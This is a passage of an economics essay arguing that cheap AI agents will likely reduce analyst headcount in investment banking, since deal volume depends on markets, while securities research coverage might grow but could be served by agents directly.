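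A single bank might manage that by taking clients from its competitors, but banks can't all do it at once unless companies do far more deals. The number of mergers and share issues depends mainly on share prices, interest rates and confidence, which cheaper presentations hardly affect. So in investment banking, the executive who wants fewer analysts has the stronger case. Securities research has more room to grow, because analysts could cover companies that nobody follows now. But someone would have to pay for that coverage, and if agents can read those companies' filings for ten cents a question, investors may prefer to ask the agents directly.
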